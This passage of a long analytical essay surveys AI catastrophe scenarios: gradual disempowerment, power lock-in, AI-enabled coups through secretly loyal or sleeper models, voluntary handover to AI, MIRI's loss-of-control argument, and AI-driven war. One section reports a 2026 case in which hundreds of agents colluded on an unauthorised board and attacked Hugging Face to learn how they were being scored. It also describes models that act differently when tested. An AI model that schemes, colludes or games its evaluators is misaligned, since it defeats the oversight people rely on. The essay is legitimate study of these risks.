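These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence quietly everywhere, but weaker reasons to expect them to keep it. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the use of machines, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. Resistance would probably work best early, while employers and armies still depended on people, but the danger would be less obvious then. Davidson is more hopeful about timing and argues that a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops,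 though this helps only if people can still correct the problem once they understand it.

### From less influence to catastrophe

People routinely delegate decisions and remain free to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic way to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the second condition mainly by claiming that people's ways of regaining influence through markets, politics and culture would all weaken at the same time.

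Even a permanent loss of influence might not be terrible. 80,000 Hours describes a version that could look like utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI manages well. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep important decisions from aligned AI, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues respond that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends, even if nobody's life got worse. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one values self-government for its own sake.

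The argument needs another step to show that people would be materially harmed. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period in which goods become cheap and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The danger comes once that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. A family's acre might then be able to support millions of virtual beings, and the government might see the family's use of it as criminally decadent. Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep a small income forever, and calls this one of the vaguer parts of the case.

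Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, people lose some influence gradually and then alignment fails, or a faster takeover happens first.

Kulveit's own warning to economists, that a conclusion resting on ten assumptions with a 60% chance each holds in only 0.6% of cases, is a reason for caution about such forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on six main claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would have a 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, chance of being true. The percentages are only illustrative, and a catastrophe might not require every claim, but about 26% would still be a high probability for an irreversible outcome.

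Duvenaud's case for keeping humans in control does not depend on the exact probability. If people keep their influence, they can still decide later that a future run by machines would be better and bring it about, but if they lose it first, competition may produce a future that no one would have chosen.

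## The view that AI could make power permanent

Duvenaud wants people to keep the ability to change their minds about who or what should run the world. Other writers worry that somebody will deliberately use AI to remove that ability. They fear a political order that is too stable, because machines could protect it from the strikes, mutinies and deaths that have brought down earlier ones. But one argument about human safety seems to recommend such an order.

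### Upheavals at machine speed

Most people who live through a war, a revolution or a mass seizure of property do so only once or twice. Machines may think and act far faster than people, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, ask what would happen if such events became more frequent in proportion. People would then have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace" and equally durable social and economic protections, though they offer this, like all their propositions, tentatively.

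Suppose, for illustration, that a society has one upheaval a century and that machines speed this up 1,000 times. An upheaval then comes every 36.5 days, or 800 times in an 80-year life. If each one carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of escaping ruin over that lifetime is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 0.03%, compared with about 99% at the old pace. To raise the chance to 90% at the faster pace, society would have to cut the risk from each upheaval from one in 100 to about one in 7,600.

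The argument depends on a condition that Bostrom and Shulman do not test, which is that upheavals would come more often if society ran faster. History gives some reason to doubt it. In 1789, when Djuve and colleagues' catalogue of regimes begins, news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. It now takes a fraction of a second, but regimes do not fall millions of times as often. Bostrom and Shulman could reply that people made the decisions throughout that period, at human speed, and that AI would change this.

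Even if machines made the decisions, many causes of upheaval would stay slow. Armies need fuel and factories, crops can fail only once a season, and some grievances take a generation to build up. Let *f* be the share of the time between upheavals spent on steps that machines can speed up, and *s* be how many times faster machines make those steps. If the other steps take as long as before, upheavals come 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as often. The results below assume that *s* is 1,000 and that each upheaval carries a 1% risk of ruin.

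| Share of the process that speeds up | Time between upheavals | Upheavals in 80 years | Chance of escaping ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 0.8 | 99% |
| 90% | 10 years | 8 | 92% |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 73 | 48% |
| All | 36.5 days | 800 | 0.03% |

If even a tenth of the process stays slow, people are nearly as safe as before. The argument therefore holds only if almost everything that leads to an upheaval runs at machine speed. That is plausible in the distant society Bostrom and Shulman have in mind, where most of the population and most of the wealth are digital. Conquest might also be more profitable there. An army that massacres a human population loses what those people produced, whereas an attacker who hacks a digital population and leaves the hardware intact takes over its output. The premise is much weaker in the first years of superhuman AI, when the economy still depends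 on mines, ports and power stations.

The calculation also keeps the risk at 1% no matter how many upheavals people have been through. A society that had survived fifty would probably be either better prepared for the next one or too damaged to withstand it. Protections might also get faster as the dangers do. For example, stock exchanges added automatic halts after automated trading produced crashes that lasted minutes.

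### Machines that enforce treaties

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI, which makes stability necessary, could also provide it. An ordinary treaty lasts only while the parties find it worth keeping or fear punishment for breaking it. A constitution depends on each new generation of judges and officers choosing to uphold it. A "treaty bot" would be an AI system, probably at least as capable as a human, built to enforce an agreement. Engineers could copy it exactly, so every copy would be as committed as the original. It could also apply terms that call for judgment, which are hard to write into a legal contract.

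Rivals would have to trust the machine before they gave it any power. They might build it together, in a form both could inspect and understand, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the machine and the more skilled side check it. That prevents the more skilled side from planting a flaw, but the less skilled side may be unable to build a good enough system. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that AI would help as much with reaching agreements as with enforcing them, since a party can still hold out for better terms.

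A government would find it easier to trust enforcement machines for use at home, because it could choose developers it trusted. This suggests that governments would get machines that protect their rule before rival powers get machines that keep the peace between them, which would be an unwelcome order.

The machine would enforce bad terms as reliably as good ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copied minds might enforce, for example, minority rights and the renunciation of war, but also tyrannical rule. They expect better coordination to make despots harder to overthrow. Better coordination could even make war more likely, if governments could reliably stop their people from revolting against a war.

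For this reason Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. This advice is hard to reconcile with ultra-stable peace unless very little is made permanent. A treaty bot might enforce only a ban on war and confiscation, and leave everything else to politics. But even that would settle a great deal, because a permanent ban on confiscation would protect whoever owned the most when it took effect, and later majorities might find that the bot treated their taxes as confiscation.

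### Elections with manufactured voters

Democracy is the usual safeguard against permanent rule because it gives the losers of an election another chance to win. Bostrom and colleagues' worry about digital voters becomes more serious if somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, as Bostrom and Shulman expect. One person, one vote could then survive only if society regulated the production of minds. Starting from a single digital mind, daily doubling would produce more than 268 million copies after four weeks, over three times the population of Germany.

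In Przeworski's account, an election shows roughly how a fight would go, or at least who would be angry. If a party manufactured voters by copying minds, their votes would mostly show how much computing power the party could buy. A party that won this way could also write the rules on who may create voters, and use them to win every later election. Copying minds would also threaten a universal basic income, because anyone who could do it could multiply the number of claimants.

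Bostrom and Shulman think that some digital minds might be conscious and have interests as weighty as a human's. Excluding them all from political power could therefore create a permanent and abused lower caste. They suggest instead that copies made through illegal mass replication could have less political power than similar minds made lawfully, even if their moral status was the same. Enforcing this would require an authority that can tell lawful copies from unlawful ones on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this means monitoring those computers, and they suggest using digital minds as inspectors, which would erase their memories of everything except evidence of a crime. Whoever controlled the inspectors would be in a strong position to stay in power.

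### How a small group could take power and keep it

A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters.

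One danger is that machines might be openly loyal to a single leader, even if the people who built them weren't planning a coup. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. Years later, the robots may carry out an illegal order that human troops would have questioned.

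AI systems could also be loyal in secret. A company's head might order an AI workforce to build hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the generation after that, until some of these systems were working inside the army. Each could pass its security tests and behave well until it had an opportunity to act on that loyalty. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. A test that catches such a model in a laboratory might not catch one built by a company far more skilled than its inspectors.

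Forethought also worries about exclusive access. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced AI, and the leader's advantage may grow once AI does the research. If a few executives or officials kept the best systems to themselves, they could have more strategic and technical labour than everyone who might oppose them.

A ruler who seized power with the help of loyal AI systems might keep it much longer than an ordinary dictator. Dictators usually need allies, who can turn on them. This ruler could dismiss even the people who had helped with the coup, and could leave AI systems in place to pursue the same goals far into the future. Potential accomplices therefore have a selfish reason to refuse, provided they realise in time that the ruler will soon be able to do without them.

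Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups check the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. It says AI companies' security should protect against their own senior executives, and that several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would help only if their systems were separate, because products built on the same compromised model would share its secret loyalty.

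Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that no single leader could remove some of them, such as limits that a supplier builds into the technology, and that others may prevent the tempting opportunity from arising. It also argues that powerful people who don't yet know which of them will win have good reason to restrain one another. That seems right about the present, when several companies and states are close competitors, but the reason weakens as soon as one of them expects to win.

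Concentrated wealth might make power permanent, even though force has not. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic and egalitarian institutions break down. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks AI differs from earlier automation because it replaces mental work, can serve the whole world at once, applies to almost every industry and matters to national security. But he calls this future a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

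### A state that is too strong or too weak

Weakening the state to prevent a coup is also dangerous. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue that AGI could push a free society out of this corridor on either side. The state could gain so much power to watch and control people that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". Or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and ability to govern, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

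Much of the argument that AI could make power permanent concerns ordinary administration. A caseworker can waive a penalty for a family in trouble, and a police officer can let a protester go home. If an agency automates these decisions, discretion passes to whoever designs the system, and changing one setting can affect how millions of people are treated overnight. Citizens may get quicker and more consistent decisions, but they lose many officials who could have hesitated over a bad order.

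Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar contest between levels of organisation. If AI helps firms coordinate, they could form cartels and block the rules society needs to restrain them. If it mainly helps the state coordinate, the state could break up cartels and criminal gangs, but also anything else people organise without its permission.

A weak state may be easier to recover from than a despotic one. People have built new institutions after many civil wars, though private armies of machines might make this much harder than it used to be. A despotic state with automated police might be able to prevent any such rebuilding. But people who have lived through disorder often welcome a ruler who promises to end it, so a weak state could lead to a despotic one. Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, along with technical safeguards and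 rules that regulators can adapt. This would keep some human discretion in government but slow decisions down.

### Values that nobody can revise

Even without a tyrant, a society could become locked in by making its present values permanent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list value lock-in among the "grand challenges" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They also argue that people cannot always leave these decisions to wiser AI systems later, because by the time such systems exist, somebody may already have decided who controls them and what they are for.

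If the governments of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Few people in power then thought they were making a terrible moral mistake. People today could be making mistakes as serious without knowing it, perhaps in how they treat animals or digital minds. Some values, such as a ban on slavery, do seem safe to make permanent, but people who make a value permanent will always be confident that theirs is safe.

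Bostrom and Shulman describe how people might lock themselves into new motives by accident. New technology may allow fine control of human motivation, and engineers may be able to rewrite the goals of digital minds directly. Someone could use this to break an addiction or keep a promise, but a person who misjudged the change might no longer want to undo it. An employer or a religious movement could press people to adopt extreme loyalty, and a government could compel its population to love its rulers, which would leave little need for policing.

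Bostrom and Shulman propose keeping an earlier saved version of a digital mind, which could observe the effects of a change to that mind and veto it. Humans cannot save earlier versions of themselves, so their closest equivalents are waiting periods and advice from people who have not made the change. These offer little protection once nearly everyone has made it.

### What could still bring down a locked-in regime

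To call any political arrangement permanent is a strong claim. Regimes have always had foreign rivals, trouble over succession and a tendency to make mistakes, and critics of the lock-in argument can reasonably doubt that AI would remove all three.

The median national constitution in Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's study lasts nineteen years. If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, that risk would be about 3.6%. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, AI would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, a reduction of 98%. That is a very demanding standard, but a regime could be a disaster without meeting it. If AI cut the risk by only 90%, the median lifespan would be about 190 years, and most people born under the regime would die under it.

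Foreign rivals are the most serious threat to such a regime. A government that forbids its people to think differently may fall behind one that allows it, and one country's lock-in lasts only as long as no other country can defeat it. This check on permanent power requires several countries of similar strength. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress could make one country extremely dominant, and a coup there might then lead to control of the whole world. Bostrom and Shulman add that a society with early access to the resources of outer space could soon far outgrow the others. Rival autocrats might also agree to stop threatening one another, using treaty bots to guarantee each other's rule.

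Succession might be less of a problem for a machine-run regime than for a human one, since an AI system does not age and could carry out a founder's wishes after the founder's death. But the regime would still need to replace old systems, and each new generation would have to keep the previous one's aims. If developers cannot reliably control an AI system's goals, the ruler may lose power. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds with the help of AI systems that only seem loyal and later take over themselves. People who think alignment is very hard should therefore worry less about an immortal dictatorship and more about permanent rule by machines.

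Digital copying can correct some kinds of error. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its founding instructions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of damage in a given year, and follows whatever at least two of them agree on. If damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others, the chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about three in a million. More copies and more frequent checks would reduce that chance further.

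Copying a mind does not remove a flaw that every copy shares. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies would let an attacker experiment on one mind until they found a weakness, then use it against all of them. The instructions will also eventually meet a case that nobody foresaw. A constitution that protects every "person" may leave unclear whether a digital mind counts as one. Somebody or something has to interpret it, and successive interpretations can change a regime greatly without any change to the text.

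### Handing over authority by choice

Humanity might also give up its authority willingly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI world regard this as one of the better outcomes. In what they call *handover*, people entrust the direction of their civilisation to a superintelligent AI that they hope is benevolent, and live on in comfort. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he feared extinction more and could see no alternative to handover once superintelligence existed.

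Supporters of handover are a minority with unusual influence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, with higher support inside AI companies. The estimate is one observer's impression, not a survey result. Williams also describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic wants handover. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's own writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

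The case for handing control to AI begins with how badly humans govern. They fight wars, persecute minorities and might use AI to set up the dictatorships that Forethought describes. A benevolent superintelligence could prevent all of this and provide the ultra-stable peace that Bostrom and Shulman think people need. According to Teslo, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If the AI really were wiser and kinder than people, overruling it would usually make things worse.

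Most people might also notice little difference. A reader commenting on an essay in Forethought's newsletter distinguishes control over one's own life from control over the biggest questions in society, and observes that the vast majority of humans already lack the second. This is a fair description of how little one vote counts, but voters can still remove a government together, and handover would take that power away from everyone.

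Humans could do well materially with even a tiny share of future resources. Bostrom and Shulman compare a future in which humans get all resources with one in which they get 0.01% and digital minds capable of much greater wellbeing get the rest. They think the second might be at least 90% as desirable from an ordinary human point of view, because advanced technology would create such enormous wealth. Authority is harder to divide than wealth, because a population with 0.01% of the say over its own future has practically no control over it.

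Alexander's condition, that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, may be impossible to meet. Suppose developers think a new system has a 50% chance of being benevolent, and that every benevolent system passes their tests, along with one in ten of the others. A system that passes is then benevolent with a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. That would be excellent for most purposes, but a permanent transfer of power would still carry a 9% risk of an irreversible mistake. The risk could be higher, because a harmful system that recognised the tests would have a strong reason to pass them. If every harmful system did so, the tests would provide no information.

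Even an accurate test of an AI's alignment would apply only to the AI as it was on the day of the test. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises Teslo's argument that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the system stayed aligned with their interests. Later generations would also have to live with a decision they had no part in. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from, and what people would still be able to do for one another if machines did everything useful.

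In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, another essay against handover, the blogger Jack Despain Zhou (2026) links the idea to smaller, already familiar surrenders to AI. Zhou mentions a speaker whose slides were full of text obviously written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a friend who set a record in a video game he had never run by giving Claude instructions for a couple of days. The most important difference from handover is that anyone can stop using a chatbot, but these cases do show how readily people let a machine do things they might have valued doing themselves.

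Authority could pass to machines without anyone formally deciding that it should. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture in which Ball, who thinks political power rests on human labour, said that the AI industry has largely accepted a future under machine control. He said people in the industry agree that this future is inevitable, not that it is good. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball expects governments to make much of their AI policy during successive emergencies, such as the rush that autumn to fix software flaws that AI had found. That would leave little time to consider where the process was leading.

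If enough people believe handover is inevitable, they may stop looking for alternatives, and that alone could make the belief come true. Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but claims that every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He accuses AI companies of rejecting handover in public without having any other plan.

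One could also delegate authority to an AI for a limited time and renew it only if things went well. Governments already do this with central banks, whose powers a legislature can take back. This works because the legislature can enforce its decision, but people could no longer force out a superintelligent administrator, so it would have to leave willingly. The safest trials would use systems too weak to resist, but their success would be weak evidence that stronger systems would also give up power.

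The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to avoid the dilemma by keeping humans in control of AI systems that help them. As Mowshowitz describes the proposal, people would monitor their AI systems closely and use the aligned ones to stay ahead of the misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path because AI is advancing too quickly. The plan would work only if something limited that pace, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak has no good method for choosing or imposing a limit.

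## The view that the transition ends in war or sudden loss of control

Barak's plan needs time for people to tell aligned AI systems from misaligned ones before relying on them. Some writers expect events to move too fast for that. They fear that a superintelligence with its own aims will suddenly end human control, or that governments will go to war over AI before anyone has built such a machine.

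### How AI could escape control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that the transition ends in sudden loss of control. It first claims that AI will not stay at the human level for long. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain.

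MIRI then argues that very capable AI will pursue goals, meaning that it will persistently steer the world towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. An AI that could complete a project lasting years would have to work around obstacles in the same way. Anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be another obstacle, because either step would make it less likely to achieve its original goal.

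A superintelligence's goal would probably not be the one its developers intended. Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food. Developers could not reliably detect a bad goal without giving the system real power, because a system that sought power would behave well until it could take it.

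MIRI argues that people would not survive a superintelligence with the wrong goal, because it would have other uses for the land, energy and materials they depend on, and a reason to eliminate anyone who might build a rival. Even a superintelligence that ignored people might expand its industry so quickly that heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI does not expect trade to prevent this, since trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from it than from using force.

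To show how such a machine could win, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In a week they would do almost 200 years of thinking. The slowest steps would limit their pace, as with Bostrom and Shulman's upheavals. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, they would advance at most ten times as fast as human scientists. MIRI accepts that physical tests would hold them back, but argues that they would plan as carefully as the designers of space probes and would favour very small machines, which can run experiments quickly. The speed of a takeover depends on how much experimental work thinking can replace, which nobody knows.

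### Why turbulence might be the wrong picture

MIRI expects few of the shocks and repairs that people who forecast turbulence predict, because a superintelligence would not start a fight that it might lose. It would make itself indispensable or stay unnoticed until it could win at once, so the last months of human control might be calm and prosperous. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would not help much in this scenario, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

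MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts and would need only one to succeed. If it made 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. But failed attempts could alert people. If the attempts came one after another, and people had a 10% chance of discovering each in time to stop the rest, they would be about as likely to win as the AI. The argument therefore depends on the AI hiding its failures or making its attempts all at once.

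A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the whole argument of *The Problem* depends on very fast progress beyond the human level, and that developers might instead have several years to work with AI of nearly human ability. They could use that time to study alignment on real systems. The commenter would have objected less to a weaker conclusion, that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival is uncertain.

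MIRI's third step also has a gap. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, but training does not pick a goal at random. Developers train AI on human writing, reward it for helping people and discard versions that misbehave. The taste for sugar is an imperfect precedent because natural selection involves no deliberate inspection or correction. For MIRI's four steps to all be true with 90% probability, each would need about a 97% chance of being true given the ones before it. The evidence does not support that much confidence, but it does not justify dismissing the danger either, because nobody has answered MIRI's point about testing.

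### What AI agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents defying their limits outside a laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

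OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time that week, but it did not know it had a reason to. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

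The incident supports MIRI's claim that capable agents treat restrictions as obstacles, and it shows that hundreds of them can cooperate without being told to. It does not show a bid for power, since the agents were pursuing something narrow and temporary, and about 500 of those on the message board did not join in. Agents waiting for a chance to take over would be unlikely to have exposed themselves for so little. MIRI answers that the first systems to try deception will be bad at it, and that observers will wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

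Another such case was a 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports on the incident and the attack as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward, knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

They add that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. A model that broke fewer rules in tests than its predecessor might therefore be safer, or it might only be better at detecting tests.

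Even rare rule-breaking would matter over many tasks. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of its tasks, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. Much of this rule-breaking might be no more serious than an employee falsifying a timesheet, and an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task is not necessarily trying to escape human control.

### How an AI race could lead to war

War could cause a catastrophe before any machine was able to take over. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would make war more likely by shortening the time for decisions, obscuring the balance of power and making each side fear that the other will overtake it.

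Governments that face automated forces may let AI make more of their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and the three authors think weaker states that are falling further behind might be drawn to the idea. AI that is not superintelligent could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might mislead it.

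*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how automated forces could turn a small clash into a global war. In this scenario, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into fleets of drones. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones respond too strongly and cross a line themselves. Leaders who try to stop the exchange look weak at home.

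The outcome depends on the strength of each response as well as its speed. Suppose each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it suffered. After 50 responses, the force is about 9,100 times greater. That takes 50 days if people approve one response a day, but less than a minute if machines respond every second. If each side used 10% less force than it suffered, the fighting would die down at any speed. Automation is dangerous here because it leaves people no time to discover that the rule is wrong.

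Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that there is strong evidence that wars do not start by accident. This offers some reassurance, but the evidence comes from past wars that people decided to fight, and a military that automated its responses would remove some of those decisions.

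AI also makes relative strength hard to judge. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can measure precisely what an AI system would contribute to a war. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side had already hacked its forces. Both sides could then expect to win and see little reason to compromise.

### War over a shift in power that never comes

A state may attack because it expects to become weaker, even if it would accept the current balance of power. Political scientists call this *preventive war*. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength.

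For example, suppose two states share resources worth 1 today and 5 over the rest of the future. War destroys 20% of these resources and gives the winner the rest. If the first state has a 60% chance of winning today, attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 6, or 2.88. If it waits and its chance falls to 20%, a later war will be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.8, and its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives up all of today's resources to keep the peace, the first state gets only 1.8 by waiting. The rival would gain by promising a larger share later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

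Suppose the first state is unsure whether its rival will pull ahead. The state expects to keep 60% of future resources if power does not shift, so waiting would then be worth 1 + 3, or 4. If it gives the shift a probability *q*, waiting is worth 4 − 2.2*q*, which is less than the 2.88 it expects from attacking once *q* is above about 51%. Because the calculation uses only what the state believes, a state above that threshold would attack even if the rival's AI project was about to fail. Mueller likewise argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress.

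China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is, and they trace the story of a race mainly to American politicians and technology companies. China might start to race if it came to believe the United States was racing.

Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making war much more destructive. If war destroyed 90% of the resources instead of 20%, attacking would be worth 0.36, and waiting would be better even for a state that was certain to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues accept that a nuclear state would probably not attack another over apparently harmless research, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw a rival's AI entering an intelligence explosion might take a similar risk. Taiwan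 produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would also increase the danger of a war there.

Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each state would expect its rivals to disable any project nearing superintelligence, and so would not start one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that Russia may have more reason than China to carry out such attacks, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The United States and China could therefore reach an understanding and still face sabotage by a third country.

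A race would also increase the risk of losing control, since developers in a hurry have less time for safety. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aiming to build AGI. If each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a disastrous system, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one would do so. Most of those projects could never have built such a system, but the example shows why one country's caution does not make it safe.

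### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In the Perry World House collection, Stanford political scientist James Fearon responds to the fear of being overtaken. He argues that nuclear weapons matter so much because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that AI had made vastly richer could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

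To escape nuclear retaliation, an AI power would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. For a disarming strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and thousands of steps would have to go right without any realistic rehearsal. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, they would all succeed only 37% of the time. If AI raised each step's chance to 99.99%, the plan would still fail about one time in ten.

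The defender could also make the task harder. Fearon suggests decoys, stricter separation of nuclear controls from computer networks, and missiles that change course at random. No intelligence could predict those random changes without the necessary information. Attempts at perfect missile defence would fail for similar reasons, and a determined enemy could deliver weapons without missiles. Fearon concludes that there is less reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival who is ahead.

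These countermeasures take time to build and have dangers of their own. For example, a state that feared interference with its communications might program missiles before launch to need no further contact, but then nobody could call them back. Fearon also concedes that mutual fear could cause a war during a crisis, a point that Rendall and colleagues stress. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire.

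They also object that a power can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything physics allows, no policy would protect anyone, and racing would make no sense either. An article in Lawfare argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins. Either way, the case for racing is weak. However, deterrence may not work on AI systems that act for themselves, since they have no cities to lose, and Fearon offers no considered view on such systems.

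### Why people and AI might fail to make peace

Simon Goldstein, one of the philosophers who propose legal rights for AI, considers war between humans and machines in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). The paper concerns AI systems that have conflicting aims and roughly as much power as humanity, because a far stronger machine would not need to bargain. Using the method of Fearon's earlier work on war, Goldstein argues that a peaceful split like the one in his example with Salib is possible only if both sides roughly agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep a deal.

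Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Tests of AI ability do not measure the chances of victory, no human has fought such an enemy before, and many people may assume that machines will always obey. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, humans think they have a 90% chance of winning, and the AI systems think they have a 60% chance. Humans will refuse any share below 72% of the resources (0.9 × 0.8), and the AI systems will refuse any share below 48% (0.6 × 0.8). These shares add up to 120%, so no division can satisfy both sides.

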